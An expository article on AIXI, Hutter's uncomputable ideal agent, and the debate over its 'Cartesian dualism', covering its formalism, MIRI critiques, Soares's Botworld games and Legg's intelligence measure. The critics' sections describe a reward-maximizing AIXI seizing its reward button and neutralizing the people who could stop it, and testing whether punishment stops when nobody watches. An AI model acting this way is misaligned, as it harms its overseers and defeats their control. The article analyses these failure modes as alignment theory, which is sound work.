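# Defenses of AIXI against the charge of Cartesian dualism, and what each side conceded

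## AIXI and the line it draws between agent and world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives the simpler ones more credence, and picks actions that maximize its expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Its value, if it has any, is as an upper limit for thinking about machines that people can build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats it as the best understood limit of this kind.

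The definition places the agent outside the world it acts in. Critics call this Cartesian dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because the agent's computation happens outside the environment and the two interact only through actions and perceptions. Most of the critics work at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among them Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. The defenders include Hutter, Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and their co-authors, several of them Hutter's former doctoral students. The two sides overlap, and their dispute is over how much the dualism matters. Leike has written with MIRI researchers, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) themselves call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

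### The cycle of action and percept

The model divides time into cycles numbered from 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with a percept $e_k$, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter 2012) gives the movement of a limb as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be scarce. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

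Two rules, a policy and an environment, generate everything that happens. The policy gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. The environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Both may depend on the whole past, which makes the setting much more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. Theorists in that field often assume that the environment's rules stay the same or that only its present state matters.

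*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) depicts the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, or idealized computers. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape for calculations, which the other cannot access. Most of the later dispute stems from these private tapes.

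### Building the agent

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it starts with a hypothesis class, a set of environments to each of which it assigns some prior probability. Hutter's class contains every environment that a program can simulate, including those that involve chance. Strictly, a program need only approximate the environment's probabilities from below, and the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one. This shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, matters for the question of AIXI's death. The justification for using such a large class goes back to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the observations.

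AIXI's prior uses Kolmogorov complexity to make Occam's preference for simple hypotheses exact. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Hutter gives each environment the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. Changing the programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Genewein and colleagues grant that it may matter in practice.

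The weighted sum of all these environments is the universal mixture, which serves as the agent's belief:

$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_k$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$. The double bar marks the actions as given, meaning that an environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions.

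AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s for predicting a sequence by weighing all programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter ones. If a sequence of bits comes from some computable distribution $\mu$, the expected squared errors of the predictions, added up over infinite time, stay below roughly $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$. This bound is about 347 when the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. Hutter shows that they still converge when actions are added, since the actions are "pure spectators" for the purposes of prediction. The guarantees for decisions carry over less well. Solomonoff's predictor also has a tight bound on the loss from its mistakes, but no agent that acts on its environment can have a similar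 bound in general.

What remains is the choice of action. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation is over the whole mixture. Hutter writes the agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for an environment. The condition $U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m$ holds when $q$, with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as its input, prints exactly those observations and rewards. The last sum therefore covers the programs that fit both the actual past and one possible future.
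- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ its weight.
- $[r_k+\dots+r_m]$ is the reward that the agent would collect in that possible future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.
- The signs $\sum$ and $\max$ alternate because percepts and actions do. The agent has to average over percepts, which it does not control, and can pick the best of its actions, which it does. A chess program that looks several moves ahead has the same structure, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average.
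- $\arg\max$ returns the action $a_k$ for which everything to its right comes out largest.

The formula sums over individual programs, while the mixture above it sums over environments. The difference is harmless because the total weight of all the programs for an environment is at most a constant factor larger than the weight of the shortest one.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs from the sum for good once their output differs from what the agent has received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist who narrows down the worlds he might be living in. No other policy has a higher expected reward under this prior, so AIXI also scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which uses the same weights. Some other agent may well do better in a particular environment.

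### An example with two environments

AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many environments, but two are enough to show how it works. An agent has two buttons. The right button always gives a reward of 0.4, and the left gives either 1 or 0. In the one-coin environment, the left button gives 1 if a fair coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2. In the two-coin environment, it gives 1 only if two fair coins both land heads, which has probability 1/4. The two-coin environment needs a longer program. If the programs are 3 and 5 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple, the prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 as shares of their total.

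At the start left offers an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. That beats 0.4, so the agent presses left. Suppose it gets 0. The one-coin environment gave this percept a probability of 0.5, the two-coin environment 0.75, and the mixture of the two 0.55. Each weight now changes by Bayes's rule, here in the form that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use, with $h$ for the history so far:

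$$w(\nu\mid h\,a\,e)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

For the one-coin environment this gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.727. Left still looks better than right, so the agent presses it a second and third time. Suppose it gets another 0 each time.

| Zeros so far | Weight of one-coin environment | Weight of two-coin environment | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
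| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.432 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.400 |

After three zeros, the simpler environment is still more probable, but pressing left now has a lower expected reward than pressing right. If the fourth cycle is the last, the agent presses right.

If three cycles remain, AIXI presses left once more. The best plan starting with left has an expected total reward of about 1.206, against 1.2 for pressing right three times. A single reward from left would raise its expected reward to 0.426 and make it worth pressing again, while another zero would lose AIXI only a little reward. Hutter did not have to add a curiosity bonus to get this behavior. AIXI explores when the information is likely to gain it more reward in the remaining cycles than it gives up by exploring, and otherwise stops.

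### Where the dualism enters

Neither of the two environments contains whatever presses the buttons, and the same is true of every environment in AIXI's hypothesis class. Each is a program that receives actions from outside itself and returns percepts.

AIXI's hypotheses can still include the agent's body. Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot, and a hypothesis can cover the robot's motors, camera and battery because they affect what it perceives. Some program $q$ may even happen to simulate a machine that selects actions much as the agent does, but the actions $a_1\dots a_m$ in the formula would reach $q$ from outside, and nothing would require them to match the simulated machine's output.

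The formula also makes an assumption about the future. It has a separate $\max$ for every cycle up to $m$, which assumes that AIXI will make each choice by the same rule and that the choice will enter the environment exactly as AIXI made it. Events in the environment can change which percepts AIXI receives, and therefore which branch of its plan it follows, but they cannot change the rule. Wyeth and Hutter locate the dualism in this assumption that nothing in the environment overwrites the policy. An environment can still respond to an action as if it had been a different one, and the case for AIXI depends partly on how far this makes up for the missing hypothesis.

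Both camps explain the situation with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without considering that the game might be computing him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this player Alexei. He can hold in his head the entire game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain and can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, is smaller than it, and is made of the same material. They call Alexei a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one, meaning an agent that its environment can change, destroy or compute. The comparison overstates what AIXI knows about itself, because a human player knows that he has a body on his side of the screen that needs food and sleep, while AIXI has no hypotheses about its own side.

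### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Computability also separates AIXI from its world. No algorithm computes $K$ or the universal mixture, though $K$ can be approximated from above and the mixture from below. Hutter describes a procedure that outputs successive guesses at AIXI's action and eventually settles on the right one, but never signals that it has. Quantities of this sort are called limit-computable. Later work by Leike and Hutter suggested, as Wyeth and Hutter report, that AIXI may be even harder to compute, unless one accepts an action that is only close to the best.

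By either measure, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it lies outside its own hypothesis class. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment, or consider the possibility that the environment contains another AIXI.

The convergence theorem applies only when the true environment is in the class. A universe that computes AIXI as one of its parts is not in the class, so the theorem does not cover it. Demski and Garrabrant, who are critics, point out that AIXI's predictions are still worse than those of any given computable rival by only a bounded amount, whatever the world is like. But the known optimality results for AIXI's actions do require the true environment to be in the class.

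AIXI is both uncomputable and dualist, so the two properties are easy to confuse, but they are separate. An agent that could run on a laptop would still be dualist if all its hypotheses took its actions as input from outside.

### AIXItl, the computable variant

Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program is a candidate policy that proposes an action and estimates the future reward if that policy takes over.

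Inflated estimates would wreck such a contest, so AIXItl begins with a long setup phase. It goes through every string of a fixed length $l_P$, checks whether the string is a valid mathematical proof, and keeps only those candidates for which it finds a proof that their estimates never exceed the true expected reward under the universal mixture. After that, the routine is the same in every cycle:

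1. AIXItl runs all the surviving candidates for up to $t$ steps each.
2. It finds the candidate with the highest estimate.
3. It performs the action that this candidate proposes.

Hutter proves that no candidate within the limits, and with a proof of the required length, can justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does.

AIXItl takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle. For $l$ = 100 bits, which is much too short for any interesting policy, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Setup takes about another $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, normally a far larger number, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ "unreasonably large". AIXItl is proof that a computable agent with this kind of optimality exists, but nobody has proposed running it on a problem of realistic size.

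AIXItl also exceeds its own limits. Its code is short enough, since the length grows only with the logarithm of $l\cdot t\cdot l_P$, but it runs too long. Every program it considers has to finish within $t$ steps per cycle, and AIXItl itself needs about $2^l$ times as many. The effect on beliefs is clearest in a simpler bounded agent that Hutter sketches on the way to AIXItl, which plans with a mixture of environments restricted to $l$ bits and $t$ steps. A single decision takes that agent at least $2^l$ times as long as any of its environments may run. No environment in the mixture can compute the agent within its time limit, so the agent lies outside its own hypothesis class, just as AIXI does.

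The estimates of AIXItl's candidates refer to the full universal mixture, which includes computable worlds in which some machine runs AIXItl. But AIXItl can access the mixture only through programs that stop after $t$ steps and proofs of length $l_P$, and within those bounds it cannot simulate itself. Even the worlds that contain a copy of AIXItl take the agent's actions as input from outside.

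## Why critics say dualism makes AIXI the wrong ideal

Critics argue that even with the infinite computing power it needs, AIXI would reason wrongly about its own situation, and that any machine approximating it would make the same mistake. The charge comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued it at length in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia. He blames Solomonoff induction for treating the world as a "qualia factory", a machine that exists to send experiences to the agent. In another of his thought experiments, engineers find a portal to a universe of unlimited computing power and run AIXI there. The agent does brilliant science for a while, then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

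Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates the critics' objection with two examples. Some mushrooms change how a person thinks. An anvil dropped on the head sends a pain signal but also destroys the thing that receives signals. AIXI's model of the world allows for the signal but not the destruction of the receiver.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

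1. Any agent that people build will be a physical object inside its environment. Heat, radiation or a falling anvil can change its computations without passing through its sensors.
2. The agent's future choices therefore depend on the state of its hardware.
3. None of AIXI's hypotheses represents this dependence, because each takes the agent's actions as input from outside.
4. Evidence cannot fill the gap. Learning shifts weight among the hypotheses that AIXI started with and never adds a new one.
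5. In some situations the best action depends on what will happen to the agent's hardware. AIXI will act badly there, unless it is lucky or its designers have arranged its rewards to steer it right.

If all five premises hold, better approximations of AIXI come closer to the wrong ideal. None of the premises is about speed or memory, so a faster computer would not solve the problem.

Nobody denies the first two premises. The third is true of the formula as Hutter wrote it, but defenders reply that some programs in the hypothesis class imitate the missing dependence, for example by ignoring the agent's actions after a certain time. The fifth premise needs the most support, because an agent can hold a false belief about itself and still behave sensibly.

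Premises 3 and 4 concern AIXI's beliefs, while premise 5 concerns its behavior. A defender must find a hypothesis that serves the same purpose as the missing one to rebut the claim about beliefs, but need only show that AIXI would act well anyway, perhaps after suitable training, to rebut the claim about behavior.

The critics made these arguments informally. Cole Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that a dualist agent like AIXI fails once it is part of its environment, so Wyeth and Hutter took up the question in 2025. They reported some results that support the critics' claim and some that count against it.

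Bensinger lists three symptoms of AIXI's dualism, all of which stem from one gap in its beliefs. AIXI would believe itself immortal, though this claim depends partly on how it weighs programs that halt. It would also care only about its own input and would not understand self-improvement.

### Bridge hypotheses

A person about to take a hallucinogen for the first time can partly predict the experience, because she has seen what the drug does to other people and assumes her brain resembles theirs. Her inference relies on what Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, which links an agent's physical states to its experiences. People hold such hypotheses with varying confidence and revise them, for instance when they learn that damage to a certain part of the brain causes blindness.

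AIXI instead has a single fixed rule, that it perceives whatever the environment program prints. Bensinger calls this rule a bridge axiom. Suppose a program simulates a laboratory containing a robot whose memory chip holds the bits 000110100110 whenever its camera sees a 3. AIXI can work out everything about the chip, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that its own perception of the 3 is identical to that pattern of bits, because it applies the same rule to every computable world it considers.

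Xia proposes to fix this with more data. Hutter's equations don't limit what the percepts may contain, so engineers could mount a scanner over AIXItl's transistors that writes a 0 or a 1 to the input tape for each transistor. With the scanner and an ordinary camera, the agent would learn which states of its circuits go with which movements of its body.

Bensinger accepts that AIXItl would learn all of that, but thinks this misses the point. The scanner's readings are further percepts, which the agent predicts just as it predicts camera images. Under the AIXI formula, the agent still plans as if every future action will take the complete history into account. It could correctly predict that the scanner will show a wiped memory chip and still make plans that rely on remembering everything that was on it. No stream of percepts can correct the bridge axiom, because AIXI uses the axiom to interpret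 every percept it receives.

Xia's better reply is that AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable reasoner, including a simulation of Bensinger thinking about AIXI. If reasoners who see themselves as physical predict better, the programs containing them will gain weight and AIXI will in effect defer to them. Bensinger answers that programs gain weight only by predicting percepts. Before the agent has suffered any damage, a program on which damage would transform the agent's experience fits the record no better than a simpler program on which experience would continue as usual. Evidence to distinguish them arrives only after the damage, so Bensinger's answer is strong for a first and fatal accident but weaker for small, repeated injuries, whose effects AIXI could observe and survive.

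He also argues that AIXI cannot reason as the person with the hallucinogen does. Even if it predicted human brains perfectly, it would have no reason to think it was similar to them, because it lies outside its own hypothesis class. Two identical AIXIs in one room could learn nothing about themselves by watching each other. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* doubted this and suggested putting several AIXItls together, with mirrors and access to one another's percepts and rewards. After enough years, the simplest program that explains all the data might be one that computes every machine in the room, including the observer, in the same way. An agent with that hypothesis could see an anvil turn another machine's percepts to garbage and then avoid anvils. Another reader replied that the destruction of a twin is still only one more percept. Neither reader offered a proof, and the answer depends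 on which programs are simplest, which nobody has calculated.

Bensinger's alternative is a hypothesis that combines a simple physical universe with a simple bridge rule specifying where in it the agent's experiences occur. An agent with such hypotheses would consider what sort of universe would "just happen to include things like me", whereas AIXI considers what sort of universe would be set up specifically to send it these percepts.

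He concedes that the proposal is informal and might turn out to have worse flaws than AIXI. As evidence that something better is possible, he points out that humans do not drop anvils on their own heads. One reader replied that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. The human case therefore proves little, since people have both a physical picture of themselves and years of supervision, and either could explain why they survive.

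### Preferences over input only

AIXI's reward is part of its percept, and it wants nothing else. Bensinger calls this preference solipsism.

Suppose that a laboratory rewards a robot running AIXI for tidying rooms. An assistant inspects each room and presses a button, which sends a current down a wire to the robot. At first, the evidence fits equally well with the reward coming from tidy rooms or from current in the wire. Then the assistant accidentally presses the button while a room is messy, and the robot receives a reward. The programs that tie reward to tidiness predicted otherwise, so AIXI discards them. From then on, it favors whatever keeps the current flowing. It may go on tidying if that is the easiest way to get the button pressed. But Bensinger argues that as AIXI learns more about the people who press the button, it will realize that the best policy is to seize the button and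 neutralize anyone who might stop it.

Taking control of the button is correct by AIXI's own standard, because it does bring more reward, as AIXI predicts. It is a problem for the designers, who wanted tidy rooms.

Reward-seizing is less closely tied to dualism than its place on the list suggests. Arbital says only that Cartesian agents are "usually associated" with optimizing sensory rewards. Alex Mennen, a participant in the same discussions, described an equally dualist variant of AIXI that has preferences about what happens inside the environment program. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model of its own hardware would also seize the button if it wanted only reward. Bensinger himself accepts that dualism and reward-seizing can each occur without the other.

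He does see a connection. An agent has to think about the world to want something for it, and AIXI's hypotheses serve only to predict its input. That is a reason to expect that giving a dualist agent better goals will be difficult. One reader disagreed, because a program that predicts the input may well contain a complete model of the universe, including times and places where the agent is absent. On that view, AIXI already has the world-model it needs, and it is solipsistic because Hutter defined reward as an input.

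### Why AIXI would not improve itself

Suppose a robot guided by AIXI's formula could install a second processor that would improve its reasoning. A human engineer would see the advantage, but the formula would give the processor no value. AIXI plans by assuming the best possible choice in every future cycle, so better hardware for choosing cannot make the plan look any better. A sharper camera or a stronger arm has value in the formula because it changes what the agent can perceive and bring about. Since processors have no such value, AIXI would also see no harm in removing the one it already has. On the critics' account, it would place no value on shielding its circuits from cosmic rays.

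Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that AIXI itself does not need upgrades. It already reasons as well as its prior permits, and assuming that it will continue to do so is appropriate for an agent that powerful. The objection concerns physical machines that people might model on AIXI, which will start out limited and will have much to gain from changing themselves.

Xia suggests rewarding the agent whenever it makes a hardware change that looks like an upgrade. Solomonoff induction generalizes extremely well, so the agent would soon work out how to earn such rewards. But Bensinger thinks it would be "trying to get you to press the happy fun button". It would look for changes that impress its programmers, so its own intelligence would contribute little to finding changes that work. He concludes that dualist agents would not undergo an intelligence explosion, in which a machine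 keeps making itself smarter, and so would be poor candidates for either a very dangerous AI or a very beneficial one.

That conclusion fits poorly with his account of the reward button, because an agent able to overpower everyone in the laboratory is dangerous whether or not it can redesign itself.

Bensinger imagines AIXI running on a hypercomputer outside the world and building computable agents to work inside it. He argues that AIXI would see dualist agents walk into volcanoes and neglect their own hardware, and would soon stop building them. If he is right, AIXI's percepts alone would lead it to reject its own design for any machine that has to live in a world.

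### Whether training could replace the missing beliefs

Xia's main defense is that AIXI's beliefs about itself may be wrong, but that this doesn't matter. Hutter's setup lets a human watch the agent and control its reward. The trainer can lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil and raise it as the agent backs away from a volcano. In a controlled setting, the trainer can also attach a magnet to one of the robot's fuses, so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. After enough lessons, the agent avoids what would destroy it without having to understand that it can be destroyed.

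One of Bensinger's answers is that some dangers give no warning. A trainer can punish AIXI for going near a cliff, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to go near cliffs, and a single wrong movement there is fatal.

The training also teaches AIXI only what its trainers consider deadly. Xia finds it absurd to worry that a Solomonoff inductor might fail to generalize from eight dangers to a ninth, but the punishments it generalizes from depend on the trainers' judgment. If AIXI meets a hazard so exotic that the trainers would not recognize it, it will correctly predict that nobody will press the punishment button and will have no reason to stay away.

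Small punishments near the edge of a cliff also do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, so AIXI may jump to find out whether there is one. To prevent this, the trainers would have to make it expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could ever collect, and avoiding that punishment might come to dominate everything it does.

Finally, AIXI will notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button. A good Bayesian would test whether the cliff still brings punishment when nobody is watching, and would find that it does not.

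Bensinger distrusts this approach because the training works only as long as AIXI holds a false belief about cliffs. The trainers are betting that they can keep the best predictor ever conceived from discovering the truth, whereas a correct belief about its own hardware would survive AIXI's tests. But his answers show only that training offers no guarantee, and no learning agent has a guarantee against a danger that kills without warning on the first encounter.

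### Soares's two games

Soares wanted a case in which AIXItl fails no matter how long it trains. He set it in Botworld, a simulated grid world from MIRI in which each robot's computer is part of the world and other robots can read its memory.

In his Precommitment game a robot called Rob starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth \$1. A second robot, Omega, stands in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The game lasts five steps, and the player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will give up its cargo in exchange for Rob's, provided that it can be certain of Rob's side of the bargain. It cannot simulate a machine as large as Rob's, so it reads the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer. They must contain a short, plain program that will drop the cargo and then wait. The winning play runs as follows:

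1. Rob moves into the right cell for inspection and puts its registers in the required form.
2. On the third step both robots drop their cargo.
3. On the fourth step Rob, which has waited as promised, loads a new program and picks up the \$100 cargo.
4. On the fifth step Rob carries it home.

A tiny program written for the purpose wins every time. Soares then runs AIXItl on Rob's computer, where it gets its percepts from the robot's input register and acts through the output register. He lets it play the game repeatedly with its memory intact, so that it can learn all the rules, and rewards it according to the score. AIXItl never wins, because it can write only to the output register, while Omega reads the registers that contain AIXItl's own code. Omega finds no commitment there and keeps its cargo. Soares adds that the full AIXI would fail in the same way in a version of Botworld able to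 run it.

His other game, HeatingUp, needs no mind-reading. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are these, with Rob's first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can work out how to exploit Omega only through a long computation, which heats up its hardware. A cautious Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob gets warm. A sensible agent would stay cool, cooperate and collect 2. AIXItl runs through its enormous stock of candidate programs in every cycle, whatever action it ends up taking, and it cannot consider pausing. Omega detects the heat and defects, so Rob gets 1.

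Both are failures of behavior that better beliefs would not prevent. AIXItl could fully understand what Omega wants and still be unable to provide it. According to Soares, the problem is that an embodied AIXItl does not control one of its outputs, its own program. Hutter's proof that AIXItl outperforms its rivals compares agents only by the actions they send to the environment. If the environment also responds to how an agent computes those actions, the proof no longer applies, and a much smaller program can do better.

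Some readers objected that Soares had tested how AIXItl was connected to the robot rather than AIXItl itself. They argued that a human would lose the Precommitment game too, since she cannot rewrite her brain at will either. One of them proposed a different setup, in which each action of AIXItl is a complete program for the robot. The robot stores a backup of AIXItl, runs the program to its end and then restores the backup. This would let AIXItl give Omega what it asks for. Soares conceded that some such arrangement would probably work, though he thought it a backward way to study self-modification. He objected more firmly to the simpler idea of letting AIXItl overwrite its own code, because after the first step the machine might no longer be AIXItl, and none of the theorems about AIXItl would apply to it. The games therefore show that AIXItl's optimality does not carry over automatically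 to a machine inside the world, but not that every way of putting it there must fail.

### The four marks of an embedded agent

By 2019 the argument no longer centered on the anvil problem. Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI as a good theory of Alexei, a video-game player, and ask what a theory of Emmy, his embedded counterpart, would have to explain. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the presses that score highest. Emmy, whom they describe as "the universe poking itself," has no such function, because her decision is itself a fact about her environment.

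They give four marks of an embedded agent, and each removes something that AIXI relies on.

- **It has no well-defined input and output channels.** A large enough world may contain copies of Emmy, and it is then unclear whether her choice moves one body or several. AIXI's formula needs to know exactly where the action enters.
- **It is smaller than its environment.** Emmy cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about her world in her head. AIXI holds all the computable ones.
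- **It can reason about itself and improve itself.** Emmy needs some assurance that the smarter version of herself will still pursue her goals. AIXI assumes that it will never change.
- **It consists of parts similar to those of the environment.** Some of Emmy's parts may pursue aims of their own and work against her. AIXI treats itself as indivisible.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the marks overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange. They also say that the best current theories of rational agency share AIXI's dualist assumptions.

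An example from two of the critics, Demski and Garrabrant, shows how dualism helps AIXI. An agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. If the agent is part of the world it reasons about, it may be able to work out in advance that it will take the \$5. Taking the \$10 then has probability zero, so the usual formula for what would follow from taking it divides zero by zero. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about the result of each action can do worse. Given enough time, it proves that taking the \$10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the \$5. The proof is valid because any statement about what happens if the agent takes the \$10 is trivially true when it never does, and more thinking does not help. AIXI would take the \$10, because its actions come from outside every world it considers, so it can consider each action and compare the results.

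## The defense that AIXI specifies intelligence and is not a design

One answer to the critics is that AIXI defines what an ideal agent would do, and that building a machine that comes close to it is a separate problem. On this view, a robot that wrecks its own circuits is badly built, and its engineers would have to fix it, but the definition could stay as it is.

### Hutter's top-down method

Hutter asks which tasks would remain hard if computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every possible game. Driving a car and surviving in nature would remain hard, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the computer should solve. He concludes that AI lacked a definition of its own problem and proposes AIXI as that definition.

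Hutter works from the top down. He starts with a formal definition of intelligence, derives a single agent, AIXI, from it, and leaves the approximations for later. Most AI research works from the bottom up, by improving algorithms and widening the range of tasks they can handle. Hutter's precedent is minimax search, which defines perfect play in a game like chess. No computer can search the whole tree of possible games, but chess programs play well by approximating the search. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

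Hutter also wrote that the theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That claim depends on separating how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it does. Suppose AIXI receives an encrypted message and the public key, which is the product of two large primes. To read the message, it must learn the decryption function, which has a short description (factor the key, then decrypt). AIXI therefore needs only a few cycles of experience to learn it. Factoring the key might take longer than any real computer could run, but computing time is not part of the formula. Hutter calls this separation one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

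The critics' objection also applies here. In Soares's HeatingUp game, the robot loses because its long computation warms its hardware and Omega notices. A theory that ignores the resources that computing uses cannot represent its other effects, such as heat, either.

The current textbook still separates definition from construction. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and then teach approximations that the reader can program. One method averages efficiently over many simple models of the environment, and another samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. Hutter had already used the phrase "gold standard" in 2012.

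The book's abstract also describes AIXI as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments". This is too strong as a general claim, because Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments AIXI never comes to act optimally. The chapters are more cautious, covering much of Jan Leike's later work and making weaker claims about convergence than Hutter's first book did.

### Legg's measure of universal intelligence

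Shane Legg, a former student of Hutter's and later a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the definition into a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers mean by intelligence and distilled it to an agent's ability to do well in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

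$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which AIXI's prior also uses. The score is the policy's average success across these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

Suppose only two environments existed, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. A specialist that earns 0.2 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other scores about 0.056. Legg and Hutter wanted this result. They point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

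The cap on total reward avoids an arbitrary choice about how much weight to give future reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to future reward, and Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to include a parameter for it. With the cap, the way reward is spread over time is part of each environment.

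They justify the weights by Occam's razor. On an intelligence test, the correct next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

AIXI, which maximizes expected reward under these same weights, gets the highest possible score. Any other agent, whether a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, has a place below it on the same scale. An IQ, by contrast, only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter score only how well an agent performs, not how it does so, so a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

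Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also accounts for a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to make a practical test of this kind.

The third of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on a draft of Bensinger's dialogue took a modest version of this position. The specialist expected approximations of AIXI to do very well in the real world but thought it "not clear" that they were the way to build a general intelligence. The specialist still considered AIXI, or something like it, useful as a theoretical benchmark. Someone who holds this view can concede that AIXI is not a blueprint and still keep the theory.

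### What the defense answers

The defense answers the objection that nobody can build AIXI. The definition of perfect play in chess is still sound even though nobody can search the whole game tree. But the critics grant AIXI all the computing power it needs, so they are objecting to the definition itself.

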